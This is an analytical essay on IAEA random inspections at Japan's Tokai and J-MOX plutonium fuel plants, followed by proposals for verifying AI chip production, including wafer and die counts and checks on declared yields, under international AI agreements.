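The operator of Tokai's fuel plant always knew when the monthly inspections were coming, because workers cleaned out part of the production line before each one. Anyone diverting plutonium could have planned around those dates. Since 2004, the IAEA has replaced many scheduled inspections in Japan with visits at random times. It began with ordinary reactors and uranium fuel plants, where it has more time to detect a diversion. It plans to use random visits at J-MOX too.

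### Declaring before the inspector comes

An inspector who visits a uranium fuel plant on a fixed date can check only the fuel there that day, and the plant makes and ships most of the year's output between visits. Keeping an inspector there all year would solve this, but by the early 1980s the IAEA had more and more plants to inspect on a fixed budget.

Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* traces the alternative to a six-country project on enrichment plants. In 1983 the project endorsed about 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls. In 1984 two American researchers, Gordon and Sanborn, worked out how random visits could also verify the cylinders of uranium entering and leaving a plant. The operator would make a declaration of each cylinder's contents that could not be changed later, then hold the cylinder for an agreed time in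 case an inspector came.

*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) sets out three conditions for this to work. Inspectors must be able to choose any item. The operator must declare the contents before knowing which items they will choose, and must not alter an item between the choice and the measurement. If all three hold, the IAEA can apply the results of a few visits to everything that passed through the plant that year.

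The first trial at a fuel plant, run by General Electric in the United States, did not meet all the conditions, apparently in part because it had no secure way to record the declarations. For the next trial, at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina in 1993, the IAEA used a "mailbox", an ordinary desktop computer sealed inside an aluminium box. Staff could reach only one floppy-disk drive, which they used each working day to record the fuel assemblies they had finished, packed or shipped. They also faxed the data to Vienna.

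Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times in six months. They unsealed the box, copied the new entries and used software to work out which assemblies should still be in the plant. On average there were about 160, of which 24 were still within their holding time. The inspectors measured about five of these, three with a quick gamma-ray check and two with a more exact neutron detector.

### The chance of catching a dummy

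Suppose the IAEA kept up this rate of 16 visits a year and the plant held each assembly for seven days. One day the operator makes four dummy assemblies and declares them as normal fuel. If a real assembly contains 470 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, the operator has kept back about 75 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity.

chance that a given visit falls within the seven days = 7 ÷ 365 = 1.9 per cent

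chance of at least one such visit in the year = 1 − (1 − 0.019)^16 = 27 per cent

The inspectors also have to pick a dummy. If they measure five of the 24 assemblies, they have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the four:

chance of detection over the year = 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.64)^16 = 18 per cent

This chance is low, but if the inspectors came on fixed dates, the operator could make the dummies just after they left and the chance would be zero. Random visits are much better at detecting an ongoing diversion. If the operator made one dummy every week, there would be one among the 24 assemblies at every visit. Each visit would then have a 21 per cent chance of finding it, and over 16 visits the chance of finding at least one would be 98 per cent.

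Shortening the holding time from seven days to four reduces the chance that any visit comes in time from 27 to 16 per cent, and shortening it to one day reduces the chance to 4 per cent. The agreed time therefore has to be a minimum, since an operator would ship the dummies first. Westinghouse planned to hold assemblies for seven days until June and for four days after that, but often packed them sooner to keep the plant running. About 20 per cent left within four days and 1.5 per cent after one day.

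Weekends further shortened the time available for checks. Nobody submitted data on Saturdays and Sundays, so about 15 per cent of the entries arrived three days late. Inspectors can't use an assembly to test the operator's declaration until the operator has submitted it, so they would have only one day to properly check an assembly held for four days if its entry was three days late. Sanborn and Lu call the share of items that escaped verification small, but this seems to understate the problem.

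A Swedish trial at the ABB Atom plant in 1995 and 1996 avoided this problem. The plant declared its work a week ahead, nearly all its material was open to inspection, and inspectors could reach the process within 30 minutes. But they relied mainly on laboratory samples, and the IAEA could not afford enough of them to have an adequate chance of detection.

### Fewer fixed inspections in Japan

Japan was the obvious place for the IAEA to save inspection effort. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, cites an estimate that Japan accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the agency's inspection activity. In June 2004 the IAEA concluded that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities there. Inspectors can take longer to notice a loss of uranium fuel or spent fuel if a country has no secret enrichment or reprocessing plant, because the material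 is of little use in a weapon without one.

The new regime began at ordinary reactors in September 2004. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the IAEA relaxed its detection goal for spent fuel from three months to one year. The uranium fuel plants followed in January 2005. Kumakura describes their system of mailboxes and random visits in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*. Planners first list possible inspection dates, chosen so that every item will still be in the plant on at least one of them, and then pick the actual dates at random.

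The Nuclear Regulation Authority confirms that the IAEA saved inspection effort at these plants, though it gives no figure. It adds that the state and the operators must now be ready for short-notice inspections.

The IAEA did not relax the one-month goal for plants that make MOX fuel, because someone with separated plutonium doesn't need a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant. A month is also too short for the system used at the uranium plants, where 16 visits over a year would give only an 18 per cent chance of detection. The IAEA could therefore make random visits to the plutonium plants only if something else kept track of the material between visits.

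### Treating Tokai as one site

Japan and the IAEA began studying such a system in September 2004 for the whole Tokai site, which includes the reprocessing plant, the plant that turns its solution into powder, and the MOX fuel plant. *The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, describes the resulting system, which the IAEA began testing in 2008.

The site is divided into sectors, each containing one kind of material, even if that material is spread across more than one plant. For example, plutonium solution in the reprocessing plant's product tanks is in the same sector as the solution in the conversion plant's feed tanks. Unattended instruments or resident inspectors check nearly everything that crosses from one sector to another. Inside the sectors, inspectors check the inventory at random times. They choose a sector, give about two hours' notice and receive an up-to-date list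 of what should be there. The IAEA planned 30 to 36 such inspections a year, in addition to the yearly inventory.

This is too few to cover every sector each month. If there were six sectors and 33 random visits, a given sector would have about a 63 per cent chance of no visit in any one month. The continuous measurements at the boundaries fill much of this gap. Inspectors can use them to calculate their own book inventory for each sector and compare it with the operator's weekly or monthly declaration.

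Kikuchi and colleagues argue that a diversion should show up whether or not the operator hides it. If the operator declares the reduced inventory, the material balance shows a loss, and if the operator declares a false one, it won't match the inspectors' calculation. But a false declaration can match that calculation if the material leaves by a route the boundary instruments don't cover. Suppose a sector should contain 110 kg of plutonium according to those instruments, and someone takes out 8 kg by such a route. If the operator still declares 110 kg, the declaration matches the inspectors' figure exactly. Only measuring the material in the sector will show that it holds 102 kg, so the random visits matter more than their number suggests.

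Two hours might be long enough for an operator to put back 8 kg hidden nearby. The instruments at the boundaries make it riskier to do this or to borrow material from another sector to fill a gap.

The effect on inspection effort is unclear. Before the change, the IAEA spent about 180 person-days a year at the fuel plant alone. Kikuchi and colleagues report that Japan's own inspectors cut their person-days at the whole site by about 30 per cent, and say only that the IAEA "might" achieve something similar because the two work together. A 30 per cent cut at the fuel plant would reduce the IAEA's effort there to about 126 person-days a year.

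But two Japanese inspectors must also stand by in case the IAEA calls an inspection. Standing by on 240 working days a year would take 480 person-days, which don't count as inspection unless a call comes. Most of the authors worked for the Japanese organisations involved, which had an interest in showing that the approach saved effort. Even they doubted that random visits alone would be enough at a large plutonium plant.

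### What the instruments will watch at J-MOX

J-MOX will pose the same problem on a much larger scale. It is designed to make fuel containing up to 130 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year. If plutonium makes up 6 per cent of that, about 7.8 tonnes will pass through the plant each year, or nearly three significant quantities a day. The process will be fully automated, so inspectors will rarely be able to pick up a container and measure it themselves.

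Chew and colleagues describe more than 20 unattended assay systems and more than 50 surveillance cameras that will send data to a central server. Software there will compare the flows and inventories and help inspectors check them remotely. The table shows how the work is divided.

| What inspectors need to verify | How they plan to do it |
|---|---|
| Powder arriving from the reprocessing plant | Continuous monitoring by unattended instruments, cameras and seals |
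| Material moving through the process | Continuous monitoring, with automatic analysis of the data |
| Transfers into and out of the intermediate stores | Continuous monitoring |
| Powder, pellets and other loose plutonium during the year | Interim inspections at random times |
| All nuclear material in the plant | Physical inventory verification, with the operator's full stocktake |
| Whether the plant matches its drawings | Repeated visits during construction |

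Several of the instruments are improved versions of those at Tokai's fuel plant. *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System* (Nagatani, Kawasue and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of two newer ones. One measures finished assemblies without an inspector present and uses neutron detectors to work out how much of their length contains fuel. The other measures samples of powder and pellets. It has to measure many samples quickly because J-MOX will handle so much material, and it must still be accurate enough to reveal a small shortfall in each.

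They conclude that both instruments met the IAEA's requirements with real MOX. The team included people who had designed the instruments, and the tests took place at Tokai, which has a far smaller throughput than J-MOX. In 2024, ten years later, Chew and colleagues wrote that the assembly counter was still being tested at Tokai.

The random inspections are meant to help the operator as well. Sampei, Shimizu and colleagues (2014) say in *Current Status of J-MOX Safeguards Design and Future Prospects* that the inspections should keep interruptions to a minimum. Inspections at Tokai's fuel plant stopped production for 25 days a year. Stopping J-MOX for as long would reduce its output by about 9 tonnes of fuel a year, so JNFL may gain more from the new approach than the IAEA does.

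### Sixteen years of construction

Shimizu and Ikegame write in *Experiences and Challenges of Safeguards By Design for J-MOX* that JNFL began studying how to fit safeguards into the plant in the 1990s. It wanted to know early what layout, ventilation and power supply the instruments would need. It applied for a licence in April 2005, and formal talks with the IAEA started the same year. The IAEA drafted its approach in 2006, and construction began in October 2010, with completion planned for 2012.

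The Fukushima accident stopped the work in March 2011. Stricter safety rules followed in December 2013, and JNFL had to apply for its licence again. For most of the next decade it built little more than the foundations of the main building and a separate utilities building. The new rules also changed the plant's design, and Shimizu and Ikegame report that this affected some of the safeguards equipment. Fitting instruments into a plant early helps less if its design later changes.

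Work on the main building restarted in September 2022. By then JNFL had moved the completion date from 2012 to 2017, then 2019, then 2022. The next target was the first half of fiscal 2024. At the end of July 2024, two months before that deadline, construction was about 17 per cent complete (Aomori Prefecture, 2024). A month later, JNFL moved the date to fiscal 2027. Its president said the safety review was taking time, according to World Nuclear News.

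One application in the review covered about 500 pieces of equipment, from powder mixers to radiation monitors, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. JNFL may not install equipment, including the IAEA's instruments, until the Nuclear Regulation Authority has approved it. Briefing material from Yonago City, in western Japan, lists a third approval in May 2026 and still gives fiscal 2027 as the completion date.

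That leaves JNFL until March 2028. It would have to complete the remaining 83 per cent in less than four years, so another delay seems likely. Even on the current schedule, JNFL (2026) plans to run quality tests after completion and start making fuel only in fiscal 2030, using 2.0 tonnes of plutonium in the first year. The reprocessing plant should have separated 2.7 tonnes by then. If both plants keep to their plans, the store will hold more than 300 significant quantities of plutonium, under seals and cameras, when J-MOX starts production.

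The delay has also left the safeguards approach out of date. In 2024 the IAEA was revising its 2006 draft to match its current objectives and performance targets for Japan, and was still negotiating the detailed inspection procedure with the Japanese authorities. The approach determines which instruments the plant needs, but some already existed. If the revision changes what they have to detect, the IAEA may have to modify them before their first use.

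Chew and colleagues write that the original cost estimate assumed a start in 2012 and that the IAEA has had to add ten years of inflation. Each further delay means paying the project's staff for longer and maintaining or replacing equipment that has never been used. Cameras are the exception, because the IAEA can send them to other plants and buy new ones later.

### Inspectors or instruments

J-MOX has no inspection record yet, so the best evidence of savings comes from Tokai, but the 30 per cent cut there applied to Japan's inspectors and did not count their time on standby. Some of the work also moves elsewhere, since operators have to submit data more often, technicians have to maintain the instruments, and analysts have to review what the software flags.

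Equipment failures could offset part of the saving. If each of 20 assay systems had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, at least one would fail in about 18 per cent of months. Cameras or a neighbouring instrument might supply the missing data. Otherwise, inspectors would have to measure the affected material again, possibly delaying the plant's work.

What goes unnoticed is harder to quantify. A tank gauge could not have shown the IAEA that Karlsruhe's operator was filtering its samples. The instruments at J-MOX will measure what their designers thought to measure, and an analyst in Tokyo or Vienna who sees an unexplained reading may not be able to tell that workers have changed how they clean a filter. Still, resident inspectors would probably see less at J-MOX than they did at Karlsruhe, since robots will do most of the work inside glove boxes. Random visits also let inspectors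 see the plant when its operator has had little time to prepare.

The IAEA could keep some of that human attention cheaply at this site. The reprocessing plant next door needs inspectors present whenever it runs, and they could visit J-MOX without the travel that makes short-notice inspections expensive elsewhere. In its first year of production, J-MOX should handle only about a quarter of the plutonium it would at full output. If the IAEA sent inspectors often that year, it could learn how reliable the instruments are before deciding how many visits they can replace.

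## 2023 to 2026: proposals to monitor chip production

An agreement to limit AI development would have to limit something that inspectors can check. Researchers usually choose computing power, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requiring inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and want governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans until somebody knows how to build it safely.

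Their figures indicate how few missing chips would matter. They calculate that 16 H100s, data-centre chips designed by Nvidia, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would reach the upper limit in 7.3 days. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, the 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million, which many governments could easily afford.

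Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. The 1,600 chips would be about one in 2,350 of those. A chip inspectorate would therefore have to notice a smaller share than at Rokkasho, where one significant quantity is about a thousandth of the yearly flow. But it could count finished chips exactly, because they are individual items.

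Harack and colleagues point out that computing power suits verification because the total is finite. The more chips a state can show are doing permitted work, the fewer remain for a secret project. This works only if inspectors know the total, and a hidden production line would make their figure too low. Inspectors therefore need to know how many chips the plants make, just as nuclear inspectors need a figure for receipts to calculate a material balance.

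### From wafer to finished chip

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, enters the line. Over several months, machines build layers of circuits on the wafer, using light to print the patterns (lithography). The finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, called dies. Testers check each die with fine probes, and a saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies (dicing).

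A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that other companies make on separate wafers. After more tests, the chips go into servers. The three kinds of plant are often in different countries, so inspectors at any one of them would see only part of the production process.

The table follows an invented batch with 60 dies on each wafer.

| Stage | What remains |
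|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 1,000 wafers |
| End of processing, after 50 wafers are scrapped | 950 wafers, or 57,000 dies |
| Testing, with a yield of 70 per cent | 39,900 working dies |
| Packaging, after 900 dies are spoiled | 39,000 chips |

Yield is the share of dies that work. If the operator declared a yield of 65 per cent instead of 70, the books would show 37,050 working dies, and another 2,850 working dies could leave the plant recorded as scrap. This resembles overstating the plutonium in waste, although somebody would still have to package the stolen dies with memory. Test results can also affect what type of chip a die becomes, because manufacturers sometimes switch off a die's faulty parts and sell it as a slower model.

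### The first proposals

The researcher Yonadav Shavit focused mainly on chips already in use. According to Harack and colleagues, he proposed a directory of chip owners in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He also calculated how many inspectors would be needed to have a given chance of catching a cheat when examining a given set of chips. The scheme depends on chips that save snapshots of the model they are training, a feature that Harack and colleagues say isn't yet available. A directory lists only the chips that somebody enters, so inspectors need production figures to know whether it is complete.

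*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending national or international inspectors into chip plants to find out how many chips they make and of what kind. The inspectors would look for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. They would use the presence of these machines to determine what kinds of chip a plant can make, and the number of machines or the plant's floor area to estimate its maximum output.

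That limit could be very loose. Suppose a plant's machines could produce 4 million large dies a year, and its operator declares 1 million AI chips and says the remaining capacity goes to phone chips. The number of machines would be consistent with that declaration, but also with an output of 2 or 3 million AI chips.

Wasil and colleagues also suggest monitoring plants continuously and checking sample chips, perhaps midway through production, for any security features an agreement requires. They recognise that a state could hide a whole production line, which inspectors at the known plants wouldn't see. They don't explain at which stage inspectors would count the chips.

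In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the plant to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to contain AI chips. They add that developers may become able to spread one training run across many small sites.

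Scher and Thiergart propose registering chip plants, inspecting them and monitoring them continuously. The chips would then go to declared data centres, where international inspectors would count them and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking lithography machines as well could probably prevent secret production for years. They describe the checks at data centres in much more detail than those at plants, and do not specify how production at the plants would be tracked.

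They rate a chip registry as highly feasible within a year, though they have little confidence in most of their ratings. They also assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They warn that ordinary serial numbers would not hold up against a state determined to cheat.

### Trade secrets

In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues consider it important to verify the chip supply chain but leave most of the details to others. They focus more on why companies and governments would resist. Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip production, stay ahead partly through trade secrets that foreign inspectors might learn. Their home governments would see that as an economic and even a military risk. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" unless somebody finds a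 way to verify production without revealing those secrets, and they don't offer one.

Inspectors could not avoid the problem by examining only finished chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to map them all without destroying the chip. Even if inspectors destroyed a few dozen chips to map them, they could not prove that the others were identical.

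This objection is serious if one altered chip could expose a whole cluster's data or defeat its monitoring, but it matters less for counting. Inspectors don't need to map every transistor to know how many AI chips left a plant, and one altered chip in a million would hardly change the total. For identifying individual chips, Harack and colleagues mention a method as simple as gluing glitter to them and photographing the pattern.

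### A draft article on chip plants

The most detailed of these proposals is Article VI of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of all plants that make, or might make, AI chips. The monitoring would cover memory and processor production, testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each new chip until workers installed it in a declared cluster. If inspectors could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

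The draft doesn't specify whose inspectors would be stationed in the plant. The technical body coordinates the work of the member states and answers to a council that at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The inspectors might therefore work for the body, the two governments or both. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods and the exact definitions of an AI chip and a chip plant to an annex they have not written. The article also contains no protection for trade secrets.

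Other articles set out much of the accounting. States would list the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction. The body could then add new production to the old list, subtract the destroyed chips and check that the result matches the new list.

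However, sets of 16 or fewer could stay off the list, and a hundred sets of 16 would contain 1,600 chips. Scher and colleagues ask states only to make reasonable efforts to notice anyone collecting them, because they don't expect many chips to remain outside the larger clusters.

They are inconsistent about how easily inspectors could recognise an AI chip. They write in one place that its appearance reveals little about its function, and in another that its large memory and specialised circuits make it easy to tell from a phone chip. Both could be true at different stages of production, because a packaged AI chip has stacks of memory beside the processor, but the processor leaves the wafer plant without them. Inspectors who counted only packaged chips would recognise them more easily but would miss any dies that disappeared before packaging.

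Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips. But their draft would also give China a veto over the body that monitors the plants supplying American companies, a much larger concession than admitting IAEA inspectors.

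### The legal position in 2026

These plans were still proposals in July 2026, when Krawec wrote in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international regulatory body for AI existed. AI therefore had no counterpart to the IAEA that could send inspectors to a chip plant. Eight months earlier, Scher and colleagues had acknowledged that the political will for their proposed agreement was missing.

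None of the existing rules that these researchers describe requires an outsider to confirm how many chips a plant produces. American export controls restrict where AI chips and the machines for making them may go. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and applies to model developers. A country could pass its own law requiring outside checks on chip output without waiting for an international body, but none of the proposals builds on such a law.

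### Two tests of the nuclear comparison

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an equivalent of each for AI models or computing hardware. She considered how complex each equivalent would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how long it would take. She discussed three examples at length.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
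|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, company announcements, research and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers | Medium |
| Itemised list of a plant's nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

These ratings depend more on who has the power to act than on the technology. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, but the hardware list requires an authority that can compel companies to submit it. Krawec calls the list conceptually sound, so its low rating is not evidence that chips are hard to count. Her list begins at the data centre, and a similar list for a chip plant would have to include unfinished wafers, loose dies and scrap.

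*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares inspection clauses in arms control treaties. They published it in June 2026 through the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, after a two-day research event in April. The centre's database contains 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015.

In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases, and an international organisation supplies the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In treaties among more than two states, an international organisation supplies them in 47.4 per cent of cases. International organisations also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring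 and use inspections to investigate anomalies.

This conclusion goes further than the data. The numbers are small, since 4.9 per cent of fewer than 99 mechanisms is at most four. A count of treaty clauses also doesn't measure how well they worked. At Rokkasho, the IAEA needed inspectors on site at all times despite the plant's unattended instruments.

The closest precedent in their article for monitoring a chip plant is an exception to the pattern. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and continuously monitored what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty allowed inspectors to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Checking only large vehicles would not be enough for AI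 chips, because someone could carry several out in a bag.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national intelligence methods came from treaties between two states. They recommend including this protection in an AI treaty with many members, where it could help states look for hidden chip plants. The monitoring network they propose would do less to verify what known plants produce. It would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud service use, and any information companies volunteered. Export data would miss chips that stayed in the country where they were made.

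### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Krawec notes that critics often reject the comparison because the technologies differ, rules for AI would be harder to enforce, and states play a different role.

Some differences make chips harder to control than plutonium. Neutron detectors at Rokkasho's store can register plutonium passing through a door, but an AI chip gives off no such signal. Scher and Thiergart concede that lost chips would be hard to find because, from a distance, they look much like other computers. Millions of AI chips are already in use. The IAEA can keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for decades, whereas better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips, so a shortfall that seems harmless one year might matter the next.

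Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, and inspection rules would have to change as quickly. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

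These last objections apply more to judging AI systems than to counting chips. Inspectors at a chip plant would need to understand chip production, but not how to build a leading AI model or what buyers will do with the chips. Scher and colleagues leave the question of use to separate checks at data centres. They would deal with better algorithms by restricting research and letting the technical body lower the limits on training. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and much harder to verify.

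In some ways, chips are easier to control than plutonium. Any uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium, but a secret plant for advanced chips would need lithography machines that only one company makes. A hidden stock of AI chips would also become outdated within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. The owner might still use the chips to train a forbidden model before they become outdated.

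In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) is more concerned about what happens after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council but can't punish it. Sanctions on Iran led to an agreement that took effect in 2016, and the United States left it two years later. In 2021, the organisation that verifies the chemical weapons ban found Syria in violation and suspended some of its privileges, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's supporter, has a veto.

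Wasil still values inspections because governments need trustworthy information to decide what to do. Agreements may weaken as governments change, but they could give researchers years to make AI safer. A state that left a chip agreement would keep its existing chips and could go on making more if it had its own plants.

Scher and colleagues try to limit this advantage by letting the council cap yearly chip production. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making machines to another member. These measures would restrain a country that still had to buy its machines abroad much more than one that already had a working chip industry.

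## Which nuclear methods could verify a chip plant's output

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Six of the proposals call for tracking chip production, but only three call for inspecting chip plants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that tracking the supply chain would be enough to enforce a cap on total computing power, without any special hardware in the chips. No inspectorate has tried the IAEA's methods at a chip plant, so we can only infer how well they would work there from their use at nuclear plants.

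### Counting wafers

A chip plant's product stays in item form throughout. A wafer is an item when it enters the line, and each die becomes one when the saw cuts the wafer up. Inspectors can therefore count where at Rokkasho they have to measure. For one plant and one period, the balance is:

unexplained wafers = opening work in progress + wafer starts − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing work in progress

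Suppose a plant begins the month with 31,000 wafers on the line. (The numbers in this example are invented.) It starts 10,500 more, ships 10,000 and scraps 495. Inspectors then count 31,000 on the line:

31,000 + 10,500 − 10,000 − 495 − 31,000 = 5 wafers

Measurement error would hide a difference this small at a plutonium plant. At the chip plant, if everyone has counted correctly, five wafers are missing, and the inspectors can ask for them by serial number.

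Chip plants already keep most of these records. They generally mark each wafer with an identifier, and their computers track the sealed carriers that move the wafers, typically up to 25 at a time. But the computers belong to the operator, so inspectors would need their own count.

Checking a small sample of carriers would not be enough. The 31,000 wafers fill 1,240 carriers. If the operator listed four carriers that didn't exist, inspectors would have to look for about 650 carriers, chosen at random from the list, to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that at least one was missing.

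The lithography machines would be a better place to count wafers. They print the chip layer by layer, so each wafer returns to them many times, and a reader at every machine would record each pass. If a wafer existed only in the plant's books, the readers would have no record of it.

Plants also run some wafers only to test their machines. These wafers need their own entry in the balance, or an operator could print chips on wafers recorded as tests.

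### The declared yield

The number of dies on a wafer follows from geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second allows for incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a large die of 800 mm², the result is about 64 whole dies. The balance after testing is then:

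unexplained dies = opening stock + dies on wafers received − working dies shipped − rejects destroyed − closing stock

This count can be exact too, but somebody has to decide which dies work. Suppose the 10,000 wafers shipped in a month hold 640,000 dies. The true yield is 70 per cent, and the operator declares 69. (This example is also invented.)

| | True figure | Declared figure |
|---|---|---|
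| Yield | 70 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Working dies | 448,000 | 441,600 |
| Rejects | 192,000 | 198,400 |

Both columns add up to 640,000, so the books balance even though the operator has kept 6,400 working dies. Once packaged, those dies would be four times the 1,600 chips that could reach the proposed upper limit on training in about a week.

A plant can easily hide one percentage point of yield because yield varies between products, between batches and as the plant learns to make a new chip. Plants also keep their yields secret because knowing the yield helps outsiders estimate what a chip costs to make.

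Chip designers have long had this problem with the plants they hire. According to the lecture slides *Hardware Metering* (2018), the plant itself decides or predicts the yield. Some designers built a lock into each chip so that it would work only with a key they supplied. But as Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) explain in *CSST*, the plant had to unlock the chips before it could test them, so it could falsely report a low yield and ask for more keys. *COMA* (2019) describes the same weakness.

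Rahman and colleagues proposed keeping the chips locked during testing. Each chip scrambles its test results so that only the designer can decode them. The plant sends the designer the scrambled results and each chip's identifier, which includes its position on the wafer. The designer decides which chips pass, checks them again after packaging and only then sends a key for each one that works, so rejected chips stay locked and unusable.

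An inspectorate that received the list of keys would know how many usable chips there were. But the scheme protects an honest designer from a dishonest plant, and inspectors would have to consider that both might be cooperating with the state. The lock also has to be part of the chip's design, so it could not cover chips already in production.

### Keeping hold of the rejects

Without such a lock, inspectors would need to control what happens to the rejects. The operator in the example has declared 198,400 of them but has only 192,000 bad dies. If the inspectors count the rejects and watch the operator crush them, the operator will either be 6,400 short or have to substitute something else for the missing dies.

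A wafer's dies usually stay stuck to a film after sawing, and a machine picks off the ones that passed testing. A photograph of the film afterwards would show how many dies the plant had taken from that wafer.

The operator could also leave the 6,400 good dies among the rejects and collect them later. They would make up 3.2 per cent of the pile. If inspectors tested 100 rejects chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one that worked would be:

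1 − (1 − 0.032)^100 = 96 per cent

Some honestly rejected dies might also pass a second test, because a die can fail by a narrow margin. Inspectors would need to learn how often this happens before treating a working reject as evidence of cheating.

Tokai's accounts had missed plutonium in the waste tanks, which shows why checking a plant's waste matters. Rejected dies should be much easier to check than nuclear waste, because they can be counted and handled safely.

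Low losses would also make diversion harder to hide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state can plausibly pass off diverted chips as lost only if some chips really go missing.

### How often to count

Closing the material balance more often lets inspectors at a plutonium plant detect smaller losses. At a chip plant, it would only let them detect a loss sooner, because a yearly count of chips can be as exact as a weekly one.

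How soon inspectors need to notice a missing item depends on how much work it still needs before it can be used, as with the IAEA's conversion times for plutonium. The intervals below are inferred from that comparison, not taken from any proposal.

| Missing item | What its holder would still need | Reasonable interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished wafer | Up to several months in an advanced chip plant | A month |
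| Finished wafer or loose die | Memory and a packaging plant | A week or two |
| Packaged chip | A server and electricity | A few days |

Even a weekly check on packaged chips might come too late, since a forbidden training run could be over by then. Frequent checks should be practical, because a chip plant can list its wafers at any moment without stopping the line, while a reprocessing plant has to estimate what is in its pipes.

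### Matching one plant with the next

Inspectors at Rokkasho have to tolerate a small difference between what leaves one tank and what reaches the next. Shipments from a wafer plant to a packaging plant should match exactly, so if 250 wafers leave, the same 250 identifiers should arrive.

But matching labels don't prove that the goods are real. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends checking that equipment runs, checking the labels for tampering, and verifying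 the identity of the company's representatives.

A number derived from tiny physical differences between chips would be harder to copy than a sticker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this technique needs more research, but rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to nuclear material accountancy.

Inspectors could check a processor plant's output without relying on its books by comparing the number of high-bandwidth memory stacks delivered with the number of chips declared. If each chip needs six stacks, someone would need another 38,400 stacks to use the 6,400 hidden dies. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three firms that make such memory.

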